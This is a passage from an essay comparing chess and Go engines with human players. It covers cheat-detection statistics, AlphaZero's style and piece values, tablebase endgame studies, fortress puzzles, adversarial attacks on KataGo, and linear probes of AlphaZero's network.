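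Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the second and third are worse than the best by 0.10 and 0.40 pawns. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) sets *s* to 0.10 and *c* to 0.50 for a player rated 2500. The formula then gives the three moves probabilities of about 65%, 31% and 4%. With the paper's settings for a rating of 3050 (engine strength), the probabilities are about 74%, 26% and less than 0.1%, so the stronger player still often picks the second move but almost never the third.

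Adding these probabilities over many positions gives the number of times an honest player would be expected to agree with the engine. In a set of games between engines, Regan and colleagues' model predicted that a 2500-rated player would play the engine's first-choice move 50.0% of the time, and a 3050-rated player 59.5%. The difference is small in any one game but becomes clear over many moves.

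For example, if a player makes 400 moves, each with a 50% chance of matching the engine's choice, the expected number of matches is 200, with a standard deviation of 10. A player who matches 240 times is four standard deviations above the expected number, a z-score of 4. If the moves were independent, an honest player would do this by chance about once in 30,000 attempts. The moves are not fully independent, so Regan's model includes a correction.

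Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, point out that a player's overall rate of matching an engine's moves doesn't show when the good moves occur. Someone could use an engine only in the hardest positions and still have an ordinary overall rate. Honest players tend to make more mistakes in difficult positions, so Turk and Polson test whether a player's accuracy rises there. With simulated players, the test caught 98% of blatant cheats but almost none of the subtle ones.

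Cheat detection works because engines choose differently from people, but that doesn't necessarily mean they have different ideas of what makes a move good. Regan's model uses no chess information except the engine's scores. It assumes that people rank moves roughly as the engine does but make errors, with larger errors less common. If people had a very different idea of a good move, this model should predict their choices badly.

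### Rook's pawns, sacrifices and piece values

Match rates count every disagreement equally, but some are much more interesting than others. In *Game Changer* (2019), the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan identified recurring patterns in AlphaZero's games, including one they called the march of the rook's pawn. Press and Golubev recount that AlphaZero often pushes its h-pawn all the way to h6 when the opponent has castled on that side.

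A White pawn on h6 takes the g7 square away from a Black king on g8. The king has fewer ways to escape, and this can still matter 20 moves later when most of the pieces are gone. Players already knew that a cramped king is a weakness, but many would have been reluctant to spend several moves advancing a pawn to restrict the king.

Sadler and Regan also describe long-term sacrifices, in which AlphaZero gives up a pawn or more without winning it back soon. In return, its pieces become active or an opposing piece is left with nowhere useful to go. Strong players have always made such sacrifices, but AlphaZero appears to give activity more weight than they do, or to be better at judging when it will last. Leading players have since adopted some of these ideas.

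One possible explanation is that AlphaZero values pieces differently. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues used games that AlphaZero played against itself to find the piece values that best predicted the results from the difference in material.

| Piece | Textbook value | Estimate from AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 1 |
| Knight | 3 | 3.05 |
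| Bishop | 3 | 3.33 |
| Rook | 5 | 5.63 |
| Queen | 9 | 9.5 |

The two scales are very similar. The pieces come in the same order, except that the bishop and knight have different values on the scale from AlphaZero's games, as they do for many players. The largest relative difference is about 13%, for the rook.

These values do not explain the sacrifices. Giving up a rook for a knight loses the equivalent of 2 pawns on the textbook scale but about 2.6 on AlphaZero's, so the values alone should make AlphaZero less likely to do it. The explanation must be what it gets in return.

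The estimates measure how much an extra piece is worth on average when AlphaZero plays both sides. They give little evidence of how the network evaluates a position, because anyone could fit five such numbers to the games of any strong player, even one who never counted pieces.

### Move 37

The best-known machine move that people would not have chosen comes from Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Commentators at first wondered if it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

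Press and Golubev note that AlphaGo's team estimated the probability of a human player choosing the move at only one in 10,000. The estimate came from a network trained on human games, so it is the same kind of prediction Maia makes in chess. According to *Matilda*, the Go program KataGo now has a network that predicts the moves of human players of different strengths and periods.

Before move 37, about 325 of the board's 361 points were empty. Someone choosing among them at random would have picked AlphaGo's move about 30 times as often as a human expert was estimated to. Experts were therefore avoiding such moves, not just overlooking this one. Go teachers generally warned that pressing down on an opponent's stone from the fifth line gives away too much territory along the edge.

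The estimate shows how surprising the move was, but not why AlphaGo chose it. AlphaGo might have had a concept that people lacked, or it might have used familiar ideas, such as territory near the edge and influence in the centre, and calculated that the influence was worth more in this position. Commentators could explain the move in ordinary Go terms once they had seen how the game continued, which fits the second explanation.

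### Good for whom?

People may also disagree with an engine because they need a position they can play well themselves. Regan, Biswas and Zhou measured how well people did in positions with a given engine score. They used about 700,000 positions from 10,317 games played in strong tournaments between 2010 and 2012, leaving out openings and repetitions.

In positions that Stockfish evaluated as exactly equal, the player to move scored about 48% of the points, according to a fitted curve. Across all evaluations, people scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower when it was their turn than when it was their opponent's. Many players would expect the opposite, since having the move feels like an advantage. The effect disappeared in games between engines.

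Regan and colleagues' explanation is that the player to move has the first chance to blunder. Engines rarely blunder, so this makes no difference for them. The engines in this study had handcrafted evaluations, and the exact figures might differ with current engines. But any score that assumes near-perfect play would leave out the same risk.

The opponent's rating matters more. On the Elo scale, a player rated 150 points below the opponent is expected to score about 30%. In these games, a 150-point rating advantage made up for a deficit of more than one pawn on the scale Stockfish used at the time, or 0.6 to 0.7 pawns according to the other engines. An engine can therefore evaluate a position as equal when it clearly favours the stronger of two human players.

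People and engines also seem to prefer different kinds of position. Between 2005 and 2008, players in a series of "freestyle" tournaments could consult engines before choosing their moves. Regan and colleagues compared the finals of three of these events with games between engines alone from the same period. To measure how forcing the positions were, they used the model to predict how often a 2500-rated player would find the engine's first choice. The prediction was 54.5% for the freestyle games and 50.0% for the engine games, which suggests that the freestyle positions were more forcing.

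In a forcing position, one move is much better than the others, so it is easier to find. The freestyle players had engine advice throughout, but they still chose positions that had fewer reasonable moves and were resolved sooner. Engines playing alone kept more reasonable moves available for longer. This seems to reflect a difference in how the human teams and the engines value positions, although it might also reflect how the teams divided their time.

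McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a network to estimate this sort of difficulty directly, by predicting whether a person's next move would be a blunder. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The network predicted blunders much better than simpler methods did.

Allie goes further by predicting how people will do, because its value head was trained on the results of human games. It uses this evaluation in a short search, which runs longer where it predicts that a person would think longer. Zhang and colleagues tested several versions in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. The version with the adjustable search stayed within 49 Elo points of its opponents' strength on average, from beginners to experts.

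Odds games, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces, show how much an engine's score can differ from a person's chances. If two copies of Stockfish played each other, the one with an extra knight would almost always win. In a 2020 match where the engine Komodo started without a knight, the grandmaster David Smerdon was able to use the advantage and won 5–1.

The Leela project has since produced networks specifically for odds games, and they have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. Leela also has a "contempt" setting, which adjusts its predictions for a weaker opponent. It then favours complicated positions where a person is likely to go wrong, even if a perfect opponent would win more easily from them. The time limits were also shorter than in Smerdon's games, which helps Leela, so the results can't be compared directly. But a grandmaster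 could correctly judge the starting position to be winning with perfect play and still lose.

### Different moves from the same evaluation

It is tempting to conclude from all these differences that engines have different concepts from people. The Maia experiments contain a good reason not to. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also measured how often the programs agreed with each other:

| Programs compared | Positions where they chose the same move |
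|---|---|
| Stockfish at depth 15 and at depth 11 | 69% |
| Stockfish at depth 15 and at depth 5 | 47% |
| Stockfish at depth 15 and the strongest Leela | 47% |
| Stockfish at depth 15 and Maia 1900 | 46% |
| Strongest Leela and Maia 1900 | 63% |

Stockfish at depth 5 and at depth 15 used the same handcrafted evaluation, with the same terms and weights, but chose different moves in more than half of the positions, only because one looked further ahead. Stockfish at depth 15 agreed just as often with Leela, which had a completely different evaluation. We might therefore see a match rate of 47% whether or not two players had identical concepts.

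Search had a similar effect on Maia. Adding a search of only ten repetitions lowered its match rate with people by 5 to 10 percentage points, although the network and any concepts in it had not changed.

Agreement on moves is also weak evidence of shared concepts, since different calculations can lead to the same move. The strongest Leela and Maia 1900 chose the same move 63% of the time, but this does not show that they share concepts.

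Comparing networks without search removes only part of the problem. AlphaZero's policy head learned to imitate its search, so even the move it picks without searching reflects what searches found during training.

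## Tests on positions whose true value is known

When an engine and a person disagree, we need positions with a known result to tell who is right, because comparing their choices can't settle it. Tablebases contain a great many such positions, and a short argument can prove the result in some others.

### Working backwards from checkmate

A tablebase covers every position with a particular set of pieces, such as king and rook against king. A program builds it by retrograde analysis, which starts at the end of the game and works backwards:

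1. The program lists every legal position with those pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks every checkmate as lost for the side to move.
3. If a player has at least one move to a position that is lost for the opponent, it marks the position as won for that player.
4. If every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, it marks the position as lost.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds nothing more to mark. The remaining positions are draws.

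For example, Black is checkmated with a king on a8 when White has a king on b6 and a rook on c8. One step earlier, the rook is on c1 and White is to move. White wins this position by moving the rook to c8. One step before that, Black's king is on b8 and Black is to move. Black loses this position because White's pieces control every square around the king except a8, so the king has to move there.

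Captures and promotions lead to different sets of pieces, so programmers build the smallest tablebases first. Storage grows quickly with the number of pieces. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) mention private seven-piece tablebases that take up more than 100 terabytes in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man later completed the first free seven-piece tablebase, as revoof announced on Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

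### Perfect play that experts could not follow

In the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a database for the ending of queen against rook. Textbooks treated this ending as a win for the queen, and with best play it takes at most 31 moves to capture the rook or give checkmate. The grandmaster Walter Browne, a US champion, played the side with the queen against the database and failed to win within the 50 moves allowed by the rules. He studied the ending, tried again, and succeeded on the 50th move. Players had learned to defend by keeping the rook close to the king, but the database often moved it far away.

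*Learning to Play* (2026) describes this as a general feature of endgames, in which the correct line can look artificial and contain counter-intuitive moves.

The ending with two bishops against a knight was a more serious surprise. Experts had believed since the 19th century that the side with the knight could usually draw by setting up a particular defence near a corner. Thompson's database showed in 1983 that the bishops nearly always win, although it can take 66 moves to capture the knight or give checkmate. John Roycroft, a British endgame specialist, then spent a long time trying to learn the ending from the database's moves. He could explain some stages of the win, but he couldn't put into words the purpose of other long stretches, and he never fully mastered the ending.

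Donald Michie, a pioneer of artificial intelligence in Britain, used the term "human window" for the range in which people can understand a correct program. A program can rely on stored answers, calculation, or a mixture of the two. People can memorize only a limited number of facts and calculate only a few steps at a time. A tablebase falls outside the window because it consists entirely of stored answers, one for each position. A program that tries millions of continuations with almost no stored knowledge also falls outside it, because it calculates far more than a person can follow.

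A tablebase is always right but contains no concepts, so good evaluation doesn't in principle require human ones. It doesn't have even a rough equivalent of "the rook is cut off from its king", because no entry is connected to any other. A neural network can't work this way because it has far too few weights to store a separate answer for every position.

### How human error depends on the position

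Researchers can also use tablebases to measure how often people blunder. Anderson and colleagues collected 24.6 million decisions from amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and 880,000 from international tournaments. All came from positions with at most six pieces in which the player to move was not lost. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

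To measure the difficulty of a position, they divided the number of possible blunders, *b*, by the number of legal moves, *n*. They call this fraction the blunder potential. It is the chance that a player choosing at random would blunder. Real players do much better than that, and a simple formula fits their results well:

blunder rate = *b* / (*c*(*n* − *b*) + *b*)

Here *c* is how many times more likely the player is to pick any given sound move than any given blunder. It is about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. If 8 of 10 legal moves are blunders, the formula gives blunder rates of about 21% for the amateurs and 4% for the tournament players. If only 3 of 10 are blunders, the rates fall to about 3% and 0.4%.

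The position affected the blunder rate more than the player's skill did. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the blunder rate more than lowering the rating by 600 points did. Tournament players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3, even though the amateurs had only three minutes for the whole game.

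Anderson and colleagues then trained a model to predict blunders, using a sample in which half the moves were blunders. The model was right 75% of the time using only measures of difficulty, 55% using only the players' ratings, and 53% using only the time left on the clock. In an online quiz, chess players saw two positions and had to pick the one in which White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the model.

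These results give a way to measure playability. A tablebase lists two positions as won even if one has 19 winning moves out of 20 and the other has only one, but their blunder potential differs. The measure is crude, since the only winning move may be an obvious recapture, but on average players blundered more as the number of bad moves rose.

In several common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones. The player to move had a forced win and no real risk of losing, so they had no reason to give the win away on purpose. Perhaps the stronger players had learned a rule that fails in these positions. If so, a shared concept led them to the wrong move, and an engine that matched their judgement would have been wrong too.

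### How close Leela comes to perfect play

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela on every three- and four-piece position in which a mistake could change the result, leaving out trivial endings. They compared a network from very early in training with a strong one from 2021. Each network chose moves first with its policy head alone, then after a search of 400 repetitions. The table gives the number of mistakes in four of the endings, where each side has a king and one other piece.

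| Ending | Positions | Early network, no search | Strong network, no search | Strong network, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 |

Without search, the strong network made mistakes in about 0.25% of positions with queen against rook, the ending that Browne found so difficult. With search, it did worst in the ending with a pawn on each side, where it made one mistake in about 11,000 positions. Haque's 2021 thesis, also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, extends the tests to five pieces.

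Mistakes were rare on average but more common in some kinds of position. Only 3.4% of the positions with queen against rook were draws, and in those the strong network made the wrong move 2% of the time. Mistakes in this ending were also more frequent at distances from checkmate that few positions share. This suggests that the network learned common situations better than rare ones, although Haque and colleagues did not check how often each kind came up in training.

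One position shows how a wrong evaluation can survive a search. White had three main king moves:

| Move | True result | Value head's estimate | Policy head's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kc3 | Draw (0) | 0.91 | 32% |
| Kd3 | Win (1) | 0.85 | 28% |
| Kd5 | Win (1) | 0.39 | 28% |

The drawing move had the highest score, and one of the winning moves had by far the lowest. Leela kept choosing the drawing move until the search had run for about 12,000 repetitions, 30 times as many as in the main test, and then switched to Kd3.

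Composed puzzles can serve as tests beyond the range of tablebases, because anyone with a strong engine can check the solution move by move. *Chess AI* (2021) reports a puzzle with a forced checkmate that Leela hadn't found after examining 60 million positions. The solution starts with a check and later sacrifices a bishop, even though the attacker is already behind in material. Leela's policy head gave the check a probability of 7.4% and a tempting capture 15.8%, and Leela spent 92.5% of its search on the capture. *Impartial Games* (2022) presents chess positions that Leela has trouble with because the winning move depends on whether some number is odd or even, the kind of pattern that decides a game of Nim.

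*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes checkmates that a Leela network finds in its middle layers and then discards, so a missed win doesn't always mean that the network lacks the idea.

### Fortresses

A fortress is a position in which one side has a large lead in material but cannot win, because the defender can keep the attacker out indefinitely. Fortresses are useful tests because people can often prove the draw without calculating many moves.

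This example comes from the test set in Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*:

| Side | King | Bishop | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | b5 | f7 | e4, f5, g6 |
| Black | f8 | none | e5, f6, g7 |

White is a bishop ahead, but the position is a draw for these reasons:

- Each pawn has an enemy pawn directly in front of it, so no pawn can move.
- A bishop stays on squares of one colour for the whole game. This one moves on light squares and all of Black's pawns stand on dark squares, so it can never attack them.
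- White's king cannot capture the pawns either. The pawn on f6 protects e5, the pawn on g7 protects f6, and Black's king protects g7.
- Black only needs to move the king back and forth between f8 and e7. If White's king takes e7 away while the bishop is still on f7, Black has no legal move and the game is a draw by stalemate. If the bishop leaves that diagonal, Black's king can use g8 and h8 and still protect g7.

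The test set also has versions with four and nine White bishops, all on light squares. With Shannon's piece values, White's lead grows from 3 points to 12 and then 27. Like the first bishop, the extra ones can't attack the pawns, so these positions are still draws.

Searching move by move doesn't help an engine much here. Twenty moves later, White still has the extra bishops and Black's king is still on f8 or e7, so the evaluation function gives about the same score as before. A person can stop calculating once it's clear that nothing can change.

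The version of Stockfish that Zahavy and colleagues tested recognized some fortresses, but its success seemed to depend on how much material the stronger side had. In one family of blocked positions, it correctly evaluated the game as a draw when Black had one bishop, but gave Black the advantage when Black had two, although the second bishop was just as useless as the first. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that engines may misjudge such positions when the extra material exceeds some threshold.

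People can make the same mistake. In a 1970 game between A. Petrosian and Hazai, Black was losing and offered his queen as a last resort. White took it and then could not break through the locked pawns. White would have won by attacking a pawn instead.

### Penrose's puzzle and a team of AlphaZeros

The best-known position of this type comes from the physicist Roger Penrose, who has argued that no computation can reproduce human understanding. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns against four White pawns, a lead of 29 points on Shannon's scale. The queen and rooks are stuck behind locked pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares. Any other first move loses, even capturing a rook, because it lets Black's pieces out.

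Zahavy and colleagues gave this position to a quickly trained version of AlphaZero. The value head alone predicted a win for White, and after a search the estimate changed to a loss, but the position is a draw.

Another test checked whether AlphaZero correctly evaluated 53 positions, made up of fortresses and variations on Penrose's puzzle. AlphaZero solved about 4% of them with a million search repetitions per position. On a smaller "Challenge" set of long puzzles that modern engines had got wrong, it solved about 12%.

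One possible explanation was that AlphaZero had never seen similar positions in training. To test this, Zahavy and colleagues let it start self-play games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. It then solved 96% of the Penrose set and 76% of the Challenge set. Further changes, such as making it try a wider range of moves, raised these figures to 100% and 94%. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the puzzles are not beyond computation, and that they are difficult because the positions are unfamiliar and long solutions are hard to find during training.

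However, AlphaZero's learning from the puzzles was rather narrow. When it trained on a random part of the Penrose set, it solved 88% of the rest. When it trained on variations of one Penrose position and was tested on variations of another, it solved only 12%. A player who understands why one blockade holds can usually apply the idea to a different one. AlphaZero seems to have learned to recognize particular blockades without forming a general concept of a fortress.

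Zahavy and colleagues then trained a team. A single network played as ten players, and an additional input selected which one. Nine of them received an extra reward for putting their pieces on different squares from the rest of the team. The team was better at puzzles than ordinary AlphaZero, and it solved two of the hardest Penrose positions. It was also about 50 Elo points stronger in games when the researchers chose the best player for each opening from the results of other games.

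The main difficulty was knowing which player to trust. On a set of 200 puzzles that are hard for engines, the team solved about 16% more than the best single player if a puzzle counted as solved when any member found the solution. The gain was about 9% when the program had to use search statistics to choose a player. On the Penrose set, choosing this way didn't help. A person who consults several engines has the same problem when the engines disagree and only one is right.

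### Small changes that mislead Go programs

In a Penrose-type puzzle, a person has to find or compose a position that an engine misjudges. Researchers have also written programs that search for such positions, mostly in Go. Go players take turns placing stones and try to surround territory. They capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added one or two stones to positions from real Go games and used a strong version of KataGo to check that the stones did not change who was winning. The attack succeeded if the program under test evaluated the original position correctly but badly misevaluated the altered one or chose a losing move in it.

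When KataGo's network played without search, adding two stones could make it play a losing move in 92% of the games. When the researchers tested KataGo with a search of 50 repetitions on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's games, they could still upset its estimate of who was winning in 58% of the games and its choice of move in 68%.

Three amateur players checked a random sample of 100 examples and could tell that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They recognized all the mistakes made without search but only 70% of those made with search, because search removed the most obvious errors.

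Lan and colleagues found that a program's playing strength was a poor predictor of how robust its evaluations were. KataGo was by far the strongest of the four programs they tested, but its evaluations were less robust than those of the weaker Leela Zero, the Go program from which Leela Chess Zero developed. KataGo's choice of moves, however, was the most reliable of the four.

A reasonable objection to this experiment is that KataGo's network also receives the most recent moves, and the extra stones make it look as if KataGo has just played a pointless move, which would never happen in a normal game. Lan and colleagues found that the network relied heavily on the last move. When they averaged its outputs for the same position reached through two different move orders, the success rate with one added stone fell from 84% to 58%. The misleading history therefore caused some of the mistakes,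 but many remained.

They found similar errors in NoGo, a related game in which captures are illegal, but did not test chess.

### Beating a Go program that is far stronger than people

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) avoided unrealistic positions by playing complete, legal games. They trained an adversary, a program that learned only from games against a fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't see the network's weights. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

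The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched with 4,096 repetitions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used 10 million repetitions, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. But the adversary lost to amateurs. It beat KataGo by leading it to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounding and capturing the ring. An amateur would see the danger and save the stones.

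KataGo usually gave itself more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring, when it was too late to respond.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server without help from a computer, so people can understand and use the weakness. Other people have used the method to beat several other leading programs, so the weakness isn't limited to one network.

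KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a new network that searched with only 32 repetitions. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo searching with 4,096 repetitions.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, which had been running for longer by then. For the second, they trained KataGo against a series of nine adversaries, each designed to beat the previous version of KataGo. The third was a new Go program based on a transformer, a different type of neural network. They trained a new adversary to attack each of the resulting programs.

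| Program under attack | Search repetitions per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after training against nine adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defended programs could still lose to some form of the ring. Training KataGo against a particular adversary did make it very good at beating that adversary, and new attacks on the defended programs often took more computing power or worked only against a limited search. But small changes to the shape of the ring, or to the stones inside it, still caused the same mistake, although these variations are no harder for a person to handle than the original.

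KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness might come from the design of its network, which combines information from neighbouring points and might fail to follow a large group all the way round. The transformer's result makes this explanation less likely, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a larger transformer would do better. They suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never meet an opponent who attacks a ring, and so never learn that rings are in danger.

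This may also explain KataGo's confidence. Its value head, like AlphaZero's, learned from self-play. An estimate of 99% could therefore be accurate for a game between two copies of KataGo, because neither would try to capture the ring, and still be badly wrong about the position.

The best chess engines may not have a weakness as serious as KataGo's, since Wang and colleagues point out that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Chess players used to beat engines by keeping the position closed. Zahavy and colleagues mention that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top engine of the time, this way in 2008. Such wins became rarer as engines improved. Of the positions that chess engines still have trouble with, fortresses are the most similar to KataGo's rings.

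### Working out why an engine disagrees

When an engine gives White +5 and a strong player is sure the position is a draw, the player may be wrong. Before 1983, an expert who trusted the standard defence of a knight against two bishops would have made this kind of mistake. The engine could also be wrong, as it would be if it gave +5 to the fortress with the extra bishop. Or it could be right because of a 60-move sequence like those in Thompson's database, with no explanation that the player could remember and use in another game.

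If few enough pieces remain, a tablebase shows whether the score is right. In other positions, the player can let the engine try to win. In the fortress, it would make no progress and the game would end in a draw under the 50-move rule. This test works best when the player or a different program defends, since a copy of the engine may share its blind spot. Two copies of KataGo playing each other would probably never reveal the problem with rings. A different program may also miss the problem, because the same attack worked against several programs.

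Researchers can also look for contradictions between an engine's own scores, as *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) does for Leela. A position and its mirror image should get the same score when castling is no longer possible. If a player has only one legal move, the score should be the same before and after it. When two such scores differ substantially, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows the true value. The test can't show which one is wrong, and it misses errors the engine makes consistently.

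All these methods check a position's value but not the reason for it. If the engine wins from a position it evaluates at +5 against the best defence available, the player has good evidence that the position was winning, but may be no better at recognizing another winning position. Roycroft had perfect answers for every position with two bishops against a knight, but still had to work out for himself what they had in common.

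## Reading human concepts from a network's activations

To find out which properties of a position a network represents, researchers usually train linear probes to predict a concept from a weighted sum of the network's activations.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether one layer of a network contains information about king safety. They take a large set of positions and give each one a number *c* for how safe the king is. They run every position through the network and record the layer's activations *z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub> and so on. Then they look for weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring this sum as close as possible to *c*:

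*ĉ* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*

McGrath and colleagues trained probes of this kind on AlphaZero. Each of the 20 layers they examined has 16,384 activations, enough for a probe to fit coincidences in its training positions. To prevent this, they chose the weights that minimize:

average of (*ĉ* − *c*)<sup>2</sup> + λ(|*w*<sub>1</sub>| + |*w*<sub>2</sub>| + … + |*b*|)

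The first part is the prediction error. The second part is a penalty for every nonzero weight, and the constant λ sets its size. The penalty makes the probe sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero, so the probe leaves out activations that contribute little. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, they turned the probe's weighted sum into a probability.

They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others. For numerical concepts, they measured success by *r*<sup>2</sup>, the share of the variation in the concept that the probe predicts. If king safety has a variance of 2 and the probe's average squared error is 0.5, *r*<sup>2</sup> is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts, half the positions had the concept, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction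 scores 1, which turns an accuracy of 85% into a score of 0.7.

A probe has to be simple for its success to be good evidence that the network represents a concept. The position determines how safe the king is, so a large enough probe could work out king safety from the positions of the pieces alone. A layer can't contain more information about the position than the input does, so it can only make that information easier to read.

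McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on the network's input. If a probe predicts a concept better from a later layer than from the input, the network's computation has made that concept easier to predict. They also assigned each position a random number and trained probes to predict it, to check that the probes couldn't fit arbitrary values.

McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from the values in Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation. These values come from 13 terms, including material, mobility, king safety and the total score, with separate values for each side and phase of the game. They chose Stockfish 8 because players had already written much about how it differs from AlphaZero. They also added 116 concepts of their own, mostly more specific ones such as forks, pins and isolated pawns.

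The positions came from 100,000 human chess games. Other kinds of game may have no such records. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) applies sparse probes to programs for small chess variants, using positions from games between different versions of the programs.

### What AlphaZero's network contained, and when

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps and saved copies of the network along the way. They probed every layer of many of these copies and found when in training, and in which layers, each concept became readable.

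| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material starts to help predict the value head's output |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The policy head comes to favour standard opening moves |
| About 32,000 | Many concepts start to become readable, and king safety, threats and mobility start to help predict the value head's output |
| 64,000 | Probes on the tenth layer predict Stockfish 8's total score with *r*<sup>2</sup> above 0.75 |
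| 128,000 | Accuracy for the total score levels off, and piece values are close to the textbook ones |

The result for the total score is striking because AlphaZero never saw a Stockfish score in training. A second training run produced very similar results for the individual concepts.

Some concepts became easier to read from the network's activations in later layers. One was whether the opponent could checkmate immediately if the player to move passed. The network must therefore look ahead at least one move before any search begins.

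This takes several layers partly because each calculation combines information only from neighbouring squares. The network therefore needs several steps to trace a bishop's move across the board. McGrath and colleagues found a pattern of activations in the first layer that marked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and later layers extended it.

By contrast, in well-trained networks, probes for threats, material and imbalance (a term that rewards certain combinations of pieces, such as two bishops) did best on an early layer and much worse on later ones. The network might use this information and then discard it, or it might store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. In either case, someone who probed only the last layer would underestimate what the network had computed.

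A few concepts were hard to read anywhere in the network. Many of these involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's bishop. The probes may be at fault, because a side can have eight pawns, so information about them may be spread over many activations, and a sparse probe can use only a few.

### Material first, king safety later

To see how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's evaluation, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the value head's output *v* from six of Stockfish 8's terms:

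*v̂* = tanh(*w*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>6</sub>*c*<sub>6</sub> + *b*)

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1, the range of the value head's output. The researchers put all six terms on the same scale, so a term with a larger weight contributes more to the predicted evaluation. They repeated the analysis for copies of the network from different stages of training.

Material gained weight first, followed by king safety, threats and mobility. Space (safe squares in the centre) came late and always had little weight. Beginners also learn about material first. In training, counting pieces is probably the easiest way to start predicting results, and an exposed king only matters if the network's opponent is skilled enough to attack it.

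Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, reached a similar conclusion from the games. Before seeing the other results, he looked at random samples of 100 games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the copy from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 mainly because it evaluated material better. He also thought the copy from 64,000 steps evaluated king safety better than the one from 32,000, and the one from 128,000 predicted much more reliably which attacks would succeed.

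Kramnik also thought that tactical skill came before positional skill. To test this, the researchers played games from ten tactical openings and ten quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained another 152 and 123. The differences are in the direction he expected, but they are small.

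### Positions the probes got wrong

The probes' errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of positions with the largest errors for a probe that predicted Stockfish 8's total score from the tenth layer. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

The two engines search differently, which explains the disagreement. Stockfish follows captures to the end before it applies its evaluation function, so the function doesn't have to consider whether a queen is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the coming capture. The researchers trained the probe to reproduce Stockfish's evaluation, but the activations it relied on apparently also reflected the capture.

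This example shows that a low probe score is ambiguous. A formula such as Stockfish 8's total score combines facts about the board with weights for how much each one matters, so a network may represent all the facts and still score low because it weighs them differently. McGrath and colleagues also point out that no grandmaster's judgement matches Stockfish's formula exactly, so agreement with the formula is only a rough measure of agreement with people.

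### AlphaZero's openings and human history

McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's openings developed in nearly the opposite way to human ones, which suggests that chess has no single natural order of discovery. Most of the earliest recorded human games start with White moving the king's pawn two squares (1. e4), and players adopted other first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down.

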